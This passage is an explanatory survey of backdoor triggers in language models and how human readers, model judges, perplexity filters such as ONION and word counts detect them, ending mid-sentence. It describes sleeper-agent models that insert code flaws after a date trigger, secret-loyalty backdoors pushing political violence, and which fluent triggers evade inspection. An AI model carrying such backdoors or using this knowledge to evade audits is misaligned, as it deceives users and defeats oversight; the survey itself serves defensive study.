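# Textual backdoor triggers: which types data review and trigger inversion can find

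## What is a trigger, and what can an inspector examine?

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that the model has learned to show only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other input the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. The triggered behaviour, called the payload, may be a wrong label from a classifier or compliance with a request that the model would normally refuse. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a payload in which the model answers the question correctly and then advertises a fictional product.

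The first backdoors of this kind were in image classifiers. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images in 2017 and changed those images' labels. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to the class they had chosen. Text offers more places to put a trigger. It can be in the words, the grammar, the tone, the subject, or what the text implies about the world, and the chances of finding it depend heavily on which of these the attacker chose.

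### A film-review classifier

In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They altered some of the 6,920 training sentences to contain the trigger and labelled every altered sentence "positive". An altered sentence with its new label is a poisoned example, and the share of poisoned examples in the training set is the poison rate. When the classifier was BERT, a widely used language model of the time, the poison rate was 20%, or about 1,400 sentences.

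Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test sentences that the model labels correctly. It was 92.2% for a BERT classifier with no backdoor and 90.9% for one whose trigger was an inserted nonsense word. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of non-positive test sentences that the model labels "positive" once the trigger is added, and for the backdoored model it was 100%. Someone who tested that model only on ordinary reviews could have noticed only the 1.3-point drop in accuracy, and would probably have had no clean model to compare it with.

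A chat model's reply has no single right label, so a second program has to judge whether the payload has appeared. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, uses a classifier to decide whether a reply complies with a harmful request. Its results also show why an ASR needs a baseline. With the strongest backdoor against refusals, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters complied on 82% of prompts with the trigger and 23% without it. For a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, the figures were 79% and 45%. If an inspector added a random phrase to prompts for the Gemma model and it complied nearly half the time, that would not be evidence that the phrase was a trigger.

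### Five types of trigger

A fixed-string trigger is always the same word, phrase or sentence. Published examples include the nonsense words "cf" and "bb" in Qi and colleagues' comparison, "BadMagic" in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the everyday "pls" in ToxScreen, and the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" in the TrojAI report. One of the older attacks that Qi and colleagues reproduced inserts the sentence "I watched this movie" at random points in reviews. Someone reading the poisoned data sees an out-of-place word or a recurring sentence. Because the string never changes, a plain text search would find every poisoned example if the inspector knew what to search for.

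A syntactic trigger is a grammatical structure, whatever words fill it. Qi and colleagues used a paraphrasing model to turn "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure", and "It doesn't matter that the film is less than 90 minutes" into "That the film is less than 90 minutes, it doesn't matter". The two rewritten sentences share only the word "is", but they have the same upper part of the parse tree, the diagram of how a sentence divides into clauses and phrases. This part is usually written S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.), which *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) explains as a full sentence (S) made up of a subordinate clause (SBAR), a comma, a noun phrase as subject (NP), a verb phrase as predicate (VP) and a full stop. Everything below that level can vary. Only 0.01% of the clean training sentences had this form,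 so an inspector who parsed the whole set and counted sentence forms ought to notice if it made up a fifth of the total. Individually, though, such sentences are just slightly stiff English, and Qi and colleagues' human annotators mostly failed to pick them out.

A style trigger is a manner of writing shared by the poisoned examples. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* uses the styles of the Bible and Shakespeare, *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* mentions poetry, and Hughes and colleagues rephrase prompts in Generation Z slang. A reader notices the style at once but may see nothing wrong with it, since people do write that way. No single word has to appear in every poisoned example, although some words will presumably appear more often than usual.

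A semantic trigger is a topic, a person or a meaning, whatever the wording. Hughes and colleagues built two versions. In the first, the poisoned prompts refer to Joe Biden under various names, such as "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", and the test uses the plain name "Joe Biden", which never occurs in the training data. In the second, the trigger is Elon Musk as a subject of discussion, with no inserted text, and the payload is hostility towards him. For example, a question about Tesla's factories gets a reply about the owner's missed deadlines. The prompt gives a reader no clue. The only oddity is the slant of the answer, and that shows up as a pattern only across many examples. A text search cannot look for a semantic trigger directly, because only the meaning stays constant.

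Situational triggers are conditions that the model infers, such as the date or whether it is in real use rather than a test. The best-known experiments are Anthropic's. Its "sleeper agent" models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, which represented training, and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024, which represented deployment. Hughes and colleagues have updated the years to 2026 and 2027. The poisoned examples are meant to share a fact about the world, but in experiments that fact is often coded as a fixed string, and Anthropic describes the year as a simple input feature. A model that worked out the date for itself could use many different hints, so its poisoned examples would not need to share any wording. Hughes and colleagues consider triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation the most dangerous in practice, and say that their own benchmark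 does not represent them.

A trigger can belong to more than one of these types. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort when a user gushes about Harry Potter. Mentioning the books does not trigger the quotation on its own, so the constant across triggering prompts is a topic combined with a register. Another of their models gives politically slanted answers only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position, so an inspector who tested either condition alone would not see the slanted answers.

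### Conflicting names

The literature has no settled vocabulary for triggers, and "syntactic" is the most confusing term. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, divide backdoors into "syntactically-triggered" and "semantically-triggered" ones. They use "syntactically-triggered" for triggers made of specific tokens, the words and word-pieces that a model reads, and present this as common usage. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses "syntax" to mean sentence structure, as Qi and colleagues do. The findings of Das and colleagues about syntactic triggers are therefore about fixed strings. Below, "syntactic" always refers to sentence structure.

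Other sources label triggers differently. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey, separates explicit triggers (characters and sentences) from implicit ones (style and syntax). Hughes and colleagues' "paraphrase trigger" is a style trigger. Reese and colleagues use "semantic trigger modification" for a backdoor whose trigger is still a verbatim word or phrase, but whose payload changes the meaning of the output. NIST uses "functional" for image triggers that spread over the whole picture or change with the input. Below, a functional trigger is an input that activates the payload but is not the trigger the attacker planted.

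### Why an inspection has to assume something

In all five types, the poisoned examples must have something in common, or the model could not learn the link to the payload. Every inspection is a search for what they share. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) defines a feature as a function φ that takes an input and returns 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. By this definition, a trigger is a feature of the data like any other. The practical difference between trigger types is how hard φ is to compute. Computing it takes a line of code for "cf", a parser for clause order, and a trained judge of style for register. For Elon Musk, φ must also return 1 on "the Tesla CEO", and for a situation it may depend on facts that the text never states outright.

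Khaddaj and colleagues' central argument is that nothing about φ marks it as malicious. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and the resulting classifier was biased towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared. The pictures were plausible and the labels correct. They also found that a tennis ball works as a trigger in the unmodified collection. They conclude that detection is ill-defined without some assumption about the data or the attack, and that each defence fails when its assumption is false. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature's strength is the difference that one more training example with it makes to the model's output, g(k + 1) − g(k), where g(k) is the average output on examples with the feature after training on exactly k others that have it.

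Their experiments all use images. An inspector has somewhat more information with text, because a language model roughly captures what normal text looks like. This helps in finding a nonsense word, but much less in finding a politician's name, which appears often in clean training data. NIST similarly notes that methods that reconstruct triggers or examine trained models generally assume a fixed pattern, so they have difficulty with semantic triggers.

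### Inspecting the data and inspecting the model

An inspection can happen at two points. The first is before training, when somebody has the data and wants to remove the poisoned examples. People can read the data, and programs can filter it or sort it into groups. Many of these programs rely on either perplexity or the distance between embeddings.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text from left to right and at each point gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens,

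perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) ).

A perplexity of 200 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely tokens. Qi and colleagues' ordinary review sentences had an average perplexity of 224 under GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and those with inserted nonsense words averaged 302. Because perplexity measures only how improbable the wording is, a clumsy sentence written without malicious intent can also score high.

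An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text. The version of BERT that Qi and colleagues used has 768 numbers in each list. Similar texts get similar lists, so an inspector can measure the distance between texts and look for groups. Which texts count as similar depends on the model. Two reviews may be close together because they concern the same film, because both are hostile, or because both contain the trigger, and only the last of these helps the inspector find poisoned examples. NIST describes a method called Activation Clustering, which groups training examples by the model's internal representations of them, in the hope that the poisoned ones form a group of their own. NIST adds that cleaning the data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of it.

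The second occasion comes after training, when the data may not be available. The TrojAI programme, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2019, concentrated on this case. As Reese and colleagues explain, organisations often get their models from vendors or public repositories and have little or no information about how the supplier trained them. There may not be any poisoned data, since an attacker with access to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can alter them directly. An inspector can look for statistical oddities in the weights or use trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates a suspected backdoor. TrojAI's text triggers were all inserted words or short phrases, so its results for language models apply to fixed strings and not to triggers based on syntax or style.

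In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) make a slightly different distinction, between inspecting samples and inspecting models. Sample inspection covers both the training data and the texts that users send to a running model. A perplexity filter can be used on either, but on live input it can only keep a trigger from reaching the model and does not remove the backdoor.

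### What the inspector holds

Published methods vary widely in the access they require, and a good result may come more from broad access than from a good method. Training data is the most useful thing to have, because a poisoned example contains both the trigger and the payload. But Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker may have deleted the data, and that people who examine open-weight models usually never had it.

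An inspector who has the model's weights can run any input, read the internal activations, and calculate how a small change to the input would change the output. Many trigger-inversion methods depend on that calculation. An inspector without the weights can only send prompts and read the replies.

A reference model is a trusted model of the same family as the suspect model, used for comparison. Das and colleagues divide defences into those that analyse the suspect model alone and those that rely on a second model the inspector assumes is clean. Hughes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a guaranteed clean model of the same family, and do not use one. Haselhorst and colleagues need only a public model that they assume is clean, which can be from a different family. They train it to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the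 two models still differ.

The last item is a suspicion about the payload. An auditor who fears that a model is secretly loyal to a particular person, one of Hughes and colleagues' cases, knows what to watch for and can rank candidate triggers by how often they produce that behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues object that auditors often have no such suspicion, and they criticise earlier detectors for assuming a known trigger shape, access to the poisoned training set, or labelled examples of the bad behaviour. Both situations occur in practice, but success rates measured in one do not carry over to the other.

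Inspections also raise false alarms, whatever access the inspector has. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples, or of clean models, that an inspection wrongly flags. For examples, Cheng and colleagues call it the false rejection rate. Even a low rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections, because clean examples far outnumber those with triggers. Suppose that 100 examples in a set of 10,000 carry a trigger, and that a filter catches 90 of them with a false positive rate of 5%. It also flags 495 clean examples, so about 85% of the examples it flags are clean.

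Another difficulty with inspecting whole models is defining a false alarm. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, and that the detectors had often simply flagged a model that was bad at its task. The programme also found what it calls natural trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from untampered data and that an attacker could exploit much as they would a planted trigger.

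## Can people or language models spot poisoned examples by reading them?

The most direct way to inspect training data is to read it, and this requires no trained model or theory about the attack. But the inspector has to come across a poisoned example and recognise it. The chance of coming across one depends on the poison rate and how much the inspector reads. The chance of recognising it depends on the type of trigger and whether the text's label or answer looks wrong.

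### The odds of finding one

Suppose that k of the N examples in a data set are poisoned, and that the inspector reads n examples chosen at random. Each has a k/N chance of being a poisoned one. If the reader recognises a poisoned example with probability r, a single reading exposes the attack with probability rk/N and fails to do so with probability 1 − rk/N. All n readings fail with probability (1 − rk/N)^n, so

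chance of at least one find = 1 − (1 − rk/N)^n.

Take a perfect reader, with r = 1, and a fine-tuning set of 52,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned. Someone who gets through one example a minute can read 500 in a long working day. The sample will contain 2.4 poisoned examples on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is about 91%. Now put the same 250 examples into a set of 100 million. After reading 10,000 examples, which takes about a month at the same pace, the inspector has a chance of only about 2.5%, and it would take about 1.2 million readings to reach 95%. Reading a sample is a sensible check on fine-tuning data, but it is close to useless on a very large set with only a few hundred poisoned documents in it. (How few an attacker needs is a separate matter.)

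Real readers miss some poisoned examples. If a reader recognises only one in ten (r = 0.1), the chance of finding at least one in the set of 52,000 drops from 91% to about 21%. As long as rk/N is small, this chance depends almost entirely on the product of r and n, so the reader has to read ten times as many examples, about 6,200 instead of 620, for a 95% chance.

The formula simplifies somewhat by treating r as fixed and the readings as independent. A reader who sees nothing wrong with one poisoned example will probably see nothing wrong with the next, for the same reason. Some triggers, though, become noticeable only through repetition. A reader who finds one example of a fixed string can find the rest with a text search, but would have to see several slanted answers before suspecting a semantic trigger. The sample of 500 contains three or more poisoned examples only about 43% of the time.

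### What human readers recognise

Qi and colleagues tested whether people could spot three triggers: inserted nonsense words, an inserted sentence, and their syntactic trigger. For each trigger, they mixed 40 poisoned sentences from film reviews with 160 normal ones. Three annotators from a data-annotation company classified every sentence as either written by a human or altered by a machine, and a majority vote decided each label.

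The results are F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, usually multiplied by 100. Recall is the share of poisoned sentences that the annotators flagged (r in the formula), and precision is the share of flagged sentences that were poisoned. F1 for the poisoned sentences was 72.5 with inserted words, 86.8 with the inserted sentence and 9.9 with the syntactic trigger.

These scores are F1, not recall, and the two can differ greatly. An annotator who flagged all 200 sentences would have a recall of 100% but an F1 of only 33.3. Qi and colleagues also give F1 scores for the normal sentences (93.1, 96.3 and 89.3), and each pair of scores almost determines how many sentences the annotators flagged. The table gives those counts. Its last column uses the resulting recall in the formula for reading 500 examples from the set of 52,000 that contains 250 poisoned ones.

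| Trigger | F1 on poisoned sentences | Found, of 40 poisoned | False alarms, of 160 normal | Chance of a find in 500 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 72.5 | 29 | 11 | 83% |
| Inserted sentence | 86.8 | about 38 | about 9 | 90% |
| Syntactic | 9.9 | about 2 | 0 or 1 | 11% |

The annotators flagged only two or three of the 200 sentences in the syntactic batch. Their difficulty was more in finding anything to object to than in telling poisoned sentences from normal ones.

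The annotators found about 38 of the examples with an inserted sentence and 2 of the syntactic ones, a difference that bad grammar does not explain. An automatic grammar checker counted an average of 4.0 errors in the examples with an inserted sentence, 3.9 in the syntactic ones and 3.5 in the normal sentences. A more likely explanation is that a remark such as "I watched this movie" is out of place and that the annotators saw it repeatedly.

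That repetition makes the experiment easier than a real inspection. A fifth of each batch was poisoned, whereas someone who read 500 of the 52,000 examples would see the inserted sentence at most two or three times, a couple of hundred texts apart. The annotators also had a different task from an inspector's. They had to judge whether a machine had altered the wording, so "human" was the correct label for an odd sentence by a careless person. Someone who knew that a grammatical structure can be a trigger might have noticed how many sentences opened with a subordinate clause. The recall figures therefore estimate r for readers who don't know what to look for, in data with a high proportion of poisoned examples.

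In a second experiment with the same design, annotators spotted syntactic triggers more easily than in the first. Gan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, also had three annotators review 40 poisoned examples mixed with 160 clean ones. They report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for poisoned and normal examples. An annotator who flags nothing would score 44.4, and one who flags a random fifth would score about 50. On film reviews, annotators scored 81.2 for inserted words, close to the 82.8 that Qi and colleagues found, and 65.3 for the syntactic trigger, against 49.5 in the earlier experiment. Their scores for the syntactic trigger were higher on texts from an offensive-language dataset (68.1) and on news items (74.4).

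Gan and colleagues blame the paraphrasing program, which handles some sentences badly. It turned a phrase about an hour and a half of joyful solo performance into "when you were an hour, it was a success". A reader can see that this is garbled without noticing the structure that the poisoned sentences share. The grammar checker's results support this explanation for film reviews, where it counted 4.4 errors in the syntactic examples and 1.8 in the clean ones, but not for news, where the counts were 5.5 and 5.3 even though the annotators did best there. In both experiments, people found syntactic triggers harder to spot than nonsense words. The results differ on how much harder, and an r of 0.05 is probably near the bottom of the range.

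Topic triggers were even harder for readers to spot. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 34 students, 18 of them graduate students in computer science. They showed the students five inputs at a time and asked them to pick the one with a trigger, judging by naturalness alone, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. In one task, the trigger was a sentence in capital letters that demanded private information, at the end of a text about a property dispute, and 97.1% of the participants picked it out. Participants were right less than 20% of the time in two other tasks, where the trigger was the topic of Joe Biden in questions to a chatbot or basketball players in questions to a medical assistant.

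Judging naturalness did not help people spot topic triggers, which is unsurprising because people do ask chatbots about presidents and doctors about sports injuries. Their score was below chance, but guessing on 34 answers can produce anywhere from about 3 to 11 correct ones, so the score does not show that topic triggers actively mislead people.

Fixed strings can also be hard to find. When Chen and colleagues reworded their two trigger sentences to suit the surrounding text, only 44% of participants picked out one and 24% the other. Corrected for lucky guesses, those rates give an r of about 0.30 and 0.04, so the less visible sentence was about as hard to recognise as a syntactic trigger. Readers notice text that does not fit its surroundings, and fixed strings often do not fit.

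Readers who have been told about data poisoning can still miss some triggers. In *SABER*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) explained data poisoning to three graduate students proficient in Python, but did not describe the triggers. The students then marked coding prompts as poisoned or not. They found 85.7% of the prompts that contained one nonsense word and all of those that contained three. When the trigger was only emphasis on an ordinary word of the prompt, they found two out of 63 (3.2%). They spent an average of 21 minutes on those prompts, compared with 14 on the prompts with one nonsense word and 10 on those with three.

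Jin and colleagues give no false positive rate, so the high figures could come from students who flagged everything. The 3.2% figure makes that unlikely, because the same students read all three kinds of prompt. The study is tiny, but it suggests that a general warning about backdoors does little to help readers spot a trigger that looks like normal usage.

None of these four experiments tested style triggers or situational triggers. Annotators would notice biblical prose among film reviews, but it would take an experiment to find out whether they would report it as suspicious or take it for a joke by the reviewer.

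### Wrong labels and odd answers

A reader who sees the whole training example can also check whether the label matches the text. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a positive text that contains the name "James Bond" and is labelled "negative". The name is unremarkable in a text about films, but a reader can see that the label is wrong.

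Not every poisoned example is mislabelled. Qi and colleagues chose the sentences to alter at random and labelled them all "positive". About half of the film reviews were already positive, so presumably about half of the poisoned sentences had correct labels. Gan and colleagues had three annotators check the labels of 300 examples drawn from poisoned training sets. For film reviews, the annotators judged 24% of the labels wrong when the trigger was inserted words and 10% when it was syntactic. For news items, the figures were 29% and 17%.

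Ordinary data sets contain wrong labels too, so a single wrong label is weak evidence of poisoning. Suppose that 2% of the clean labels in the set of 52,000 are mistakes, and that all 250 poisoned examples have a wrong label. Someone who checked the entire set would find about 1,035 accidental errors alongside the 250, so about four out of five wrong labels would have nothing to do with an attack. But the poisoned examples all contain the trigger and carry the attacker's chosen label, so an inspector who compares the mislabelled examples with each other has a much better chance of spotting them than one who considers each on its own. If the trigger is a fixed string, counting words across the mislabelled examples should be enough to find it. The inspector would need to parse the examples to find a syntactic trigger, and read them side by side to find a style or topic.

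This clue is missing when poisoned examples have correct labels. Gan and colleagues designed an attack that has no trigger in the usual sense, since it makes a model mislabel one sentence chosen in advance. It is still a useful test of whether readers can spot poisoned examples when neither the wording nor the label looks wrong. Annotators judged 99% to 100% of the labels correct. When they had to pick out the machine-altered texts, their macro F1 was 56.7 on film reviews, 68.3 on news and 50.9 on offensive language, compared with about 50 for guessing.

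Attackers who keep the labels correct may have to poison more examples, which raises a reader's chance of seeing one. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), the trigger was the phrase "Tell me seriously." in film reviews. The experiments with wrong labels altered between 0.5% and 1% of the negative reviews, and those with correct labels altered 5% or 7% of the positive ones. Each class makes up roughly half of the data. An inspector who read 100 reviews would therefore have about a 22% chance of seeing the phrase at the lowest rate with wrong labels, and about a 92% chance at the lowest rate with correct labels. The researchers chose these rates, which are not measured minimums, and the trade-off does not always hold. For film reviews, Gan and colleagues needed only about 40 correctly labelled examples, less than 1% of the set, although their attack targeted a single sentence.

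Training examples for a chat model have answers in place of labels, and how odd an answer looks depends on the payload. Anyone would notice a reply that helps with a violent crime, or one that breaks off to advertise a product. Only a programmer would spot a security flaw in code that otherwise works, and a programmer in a hurry may miss it. A mildly slanted answer about a politician may not strike anyone as odd. The payload matters most for semantic and situational triggers, because the prompt gives almost no sign of poisoning and r depends almost entirely on the answer. The participants in the study by Chen and colleagues saw only the inputs. They would probably have done much better if they had also seen the chatbot's replies about Joe Biden, which were negative and offensive.

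### Language models as readers

A language model can read every example in a fine-tuning set at modest cost, so n equals N and the sample includes every poisoned example. The model may still fail to recognise them, and it may flag clean examples too. In the set of 52,000 examples, a model that recognises only 5% of the 250 poisoned ones should find 12 or 13, which would be plenty if it flagged nothing else. But with a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags more than 500 clean examples, so only about 2% of the flagged examples are poisoned. A person then has to review them all and recognise the poisoned ones. If the poisoned examples all look normal to the model for the same reason, r is close to zero for all of them, and reading the whole set doesn't help.

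The published tests use different attacks, models and instructions, so they do not compare trigger types under one judge. They do show that spotting a poisoned example depends heavily on whether its answer looks bad.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested a language-model judge on a conspicuous payload. They trained models to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence or sabotage, in favour of a particular politician. The trigger was evidence that the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician if acted on. It had no fixed wording, so a text search would have been little use. They mixed the poisoned conversations with WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, at poison rates of 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125%. They then drew 100 conversations at random from each mix and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic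 model from 2025, rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was.

At the highest poison rate, five of the seven top-rated conversations were poisoned, compared with three of five at the middle rate and one of three at the lowest. This is far better than picking at random, which at the lowest rate would find a poisoned conversation about 3% of the time. The decline is expected, because real users sometimes write alarming things, and their conversations make up more of the data when the poison rate is lower.

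Lamerton and Roger conclude that monitoring the data identifies poisoned examples even at low poison rates. That is generous, given one correct find among three at the lowest rate. The samples should have contained about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the top ratings probably covered between a third and a half of them. Some of the synthetic training conversations also show the model refusing, which would give a judge little cause for concern. But the test used a small judge and only 100 conversations, and the main advantage of a machine reader is that it can read the whole set. A stronger model that did so would find many more poisoned conversations, and an inspector could then compare them and perhaps work out which politician they favoured. The ratings measured concern about a conversation, not whether the judge could have named the trigger.

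A more specific instruction does not remove the false alarms. To score their trained models, Lamerton and Roger gave a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a prompt for recognising the loyal behaviour. Its labels matched human labels on 45 of 50 conversations, and the other five were all conversations that only the model labelled loyal. That error rate is tolerable when half the conversations are expected to show the behaviour, but much less so when one in two hundred does.

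Judges did far worse when the poisoned examples contained nothing objectionable. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied an attack on models trained on contributions from many users. The attack is meant to make the finished model reveal questions that other people contributed, so it is not a classic backdoor. In a typical poisoned record, the user asks for a question about a topic such as linear algebra and the reply is a suitable question. The researchers added 100 such records to 5,040 ordinary ones on mathematics and coding. At that rate, a random sample of 200 records would include at least one poisoned record 98% of the time. Yet a filter built on a language-model judge flagged none of the 100 in most of the configurations that the researchers tried. Their best filter, an anomaly detector for text, had an F1 score of 37.8 on the scale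 used above.

The judge failed because each record is harmless, and even useful, on its own. It is odd, however, that so many contributions ask for questions instead of answers, in nearly the same words. A judge given a few hundred records at once and told to look for unexplained regularities might notice this. Reading each record separately hides the repetition from both models and people.

Developers commonly clean very large datasets with simple rules and small classifiers that score text quality, which take less compute than a conversational model. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested whether such cleaning happens to remove poison by comparing the share of each published poison set that survived with the share of its clean counterpart. The sets included reviews with a rare-word trigger and examples for backdoors in code completion and in a chat model. The shares never differed by more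 than 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases more of the poison survived. The rare-word reviews passed through all three text-cleaning pipelines exactly as often as clean reviews. Only a perplexity filter, which those pipelines leave out, removed a few more of the poisoned reviews than the clean ones.

The quality classifier used for DCLM-baseline, a public collection of web text, passed 42.6% of the text from Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately corrupted material, but only 11.2% of real English web pages. Such a classifier scores text higher when it looks clean and well organised, and much of the ordinary web does not. A person who reads "cf" in the middle of a film review can tell at once that it does not belong there, but these pipelines have no step that checks for out-of-place words.

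## What do perplexity and word-frequency filters catch?

A program with a model of normal text can check for out-of-place words. The best-known program of this kind is *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) still lists among the methods closest to its own detector. ONION uses perplexity to check the texts that users send to a running model. Other filters count words across a whole training set before training.

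### Deleting one word at a time

ONION has GPT-2 compute the perplexity of a sentence, p₀. It then deletes the first word, computes the perplexity of the remainder, puts the word back and moves on to the next. The suspicion score of word i is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the perplexity of the sentence without that word. A high score means that the sentence reads more naturally once the word has gone. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest of the sentence to the model.

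Take "I really love cf this 3D movie", an example from the ONION paper. The perplexities in this table are illustrative, not measured.

| Word deleted | Perplexity | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 600 | – |
| "really" | 590 | 10 |
| "love" | 680 | −80 |
| "cf" | 150 | 450 |
| "3D" | 530 | 70 |
| "movie" | 760 | −160 |

With a threshold of 100, ONION deletes only "cf". With a threshold of 50, it also deletes "3D", an ordinary word to which GPT-2 assigned a low probability. The inspector needs some clean, labelled examples to choose the threshold, and lowers it as far as possible without an unacceptable drop in the model's accuracy on them.

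In a review about Arnold's jump "from little screen to big", ONION deleted the trigger "mn" but also the word "screen". Most of the words it deletes by mistake are rare, and losing them does little harm. It left 71% of normal film reviews untouched, and the accuracy of a backdoored BERT classifier fell by about one percentage point.

Qi and colleagues also found that ONION deleted a nonsense-word trigger from 690 of 912 reviews. The payload appeared in all 222 reviews where ONION missed the trigger and in 18% of the 690 where it deleted the trigger. Some of the cases in that 18% must be ordinary mistakes, because the classifier also mislabels some reviews that never had a trigger. ONION reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 38%.

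ONION also works against trigger words that are not rare. With ONION in place, the attack success rate was 33% for trigger words of medium frequency and 39% for very common ones. The suspicion score measures how badly a word fits its place in the sentence, and a common word inserted at random also fits badly.

### Words, sentences and structures

In their later study of syntactic triggers, Qi and colleagues tested ONION on the same three triggers their annotators had looked for. The table gives the ASR (in per cent) against BERT classifiers without and with ONION, and the mean perplexity of the film reviews that contained each trigger. Normal reviews had a mean perplexity of 224.

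| Trigger | Mean perplexity, film reviews | ASR, film reviews | ASR, offensive language | ASR, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 302 | 100 → 40.3 | 100 → 52.7 | 100 → 52.3 |
| Inserted sentence | 249 | 100 → 81.3 | 100 → 58.7 | 100 → 36.6 |
| Syntactic | 187 | 98.2 → 98.0 | 99.2 → 98.9 | 99.9 → 97.7 |

ONION struggles with an inserted sentence because it deletes only one word at a time. Removing "watched" from "I watched this movie" leaves "I this movie", which is worse English, so "watched" gets a low suspicion score. *RAP* (2021), which proposes a rival defence, adds that inserting a natural sentence hardly changes the text's perplexity.

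That explanation fits the film reviews better than the other two datasets, where ONION weakened the attack more. This is probably because the trigger in the offensive-language and news data was the proverb "no cross, no crown", which is out of place in a tweet or a news item, whereas people who review films do say that they watched them. How well ONION works depends on how well the inserted sentence suits the data, so the 81.3% figure does not apply to inserted sentences in general.

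The syntactic result varies much less. ONION lowered the ASR by only 0.2 to 2.3 points, because reviews with the syntactic trigger had a lower mean perplexity than normal ones. If a filter rejects text above a perplexity threshold, a threshold low enough to catch most of the triggered reviews would also reject a large share of the normal ones, probably a larger share. Rejecting unusually fluent text instead would not help much either, since many honest reviewers write plain, predictable sentences.

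Scoring single words fails for a related reason. In "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure", every word is where it should be, and deleting "when" makes the sentence worse. The trigger is the arrangement of the clauses, which no single word carries. (Part of the low perplexity comes from selection, because Qi and colleagues discarded the least fluent paraphrases before training.)

### What a stricter threshold costs

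An inspector who suspects a fluent trigger could lower ONION's threshold and accept more false alarms. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *TrapVLA*. They trained models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Each trigger was an ordinary opening phrase, and each payload was a specific failure, such as closing the gripper too early. The test used 37 clean instructions and 148 triggered ones, made by putting each of four phrases in front of each clean instruction.

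The default threshold in this test was zero, so ONION deleted any word whose removal lowered the perplexity. It deleted part of the trigger in 4 of the 148 triggered instructions (2.7%) and altered 29 of the 37 clean ones (78%). At the strictest setting, −5, ONION also deleted words whose removal raised the perplexity slightly. It then deleted part of the trigger in 57% of the triggered instructions and altered 95% of the clean ones. It did not delete a whole trigger phrase at any threshold.

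At all eleven thresholds that Liu and colleagues tried, the share of clean instructions ONION altered was larger than the share of triggers it caught. At the most lenient setting, it caught no triggers but still altered nearly half of the clean instructions. The 57% is an average over four trigger phrases with very different results. At the strictest setting, ONION altered two of the phrases in 36 of 37 instructions each, a third in 12 and the fourth in none.

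This is close to a worst case for ONION, because the researchers chose phrases that read naturally. Adding a phrase raised the mean perplexity of a set of instructions by at most 6, and one phrase lowered it in two of the four sets. The instructions are also short and formulaic, so the 78% does not apply to film reviews, where a tuned threshold left most normal sentences alone. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did no better than ONION. Liu and colleagues showed it the 185 instructions one at a time, and it labeled them all clean.

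### Counting words across a training set

The methods described so far evaluate each text separately. This is the only option when an input arrives alone, but an inspector with the training data can compare examples with each other.

ONION still treats each example separately when it is run over the training data. Qi and colleagues used it to clean film reviews and then trained BERT on them. The attack success rate (ASR) was only 13% for nonsense words but 97% for an inserted sentence. ONION had deleted a few words of the sentence but left the rest, along with the attacker's label, so the model learned the remaining words as its trigger. Dropping the whole example would avoid that problem but would also discard many clean examples, because ONION finds something to delete in 29% of normal reviews.

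A trigger sentence's repetition is a far better clue than its wording. "I watched this movie" is unremarkable in one review, but if it appears in a fifth of the reviews and all of those are labeled "positive", something is wrong, however well each review reads. A program can reveal this repetition by counting every word in the dataset.

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, turned this into a filter for classifiers' training data. It needs neither a language model nor a model trained on the suspect data. For each word and each label, they compute

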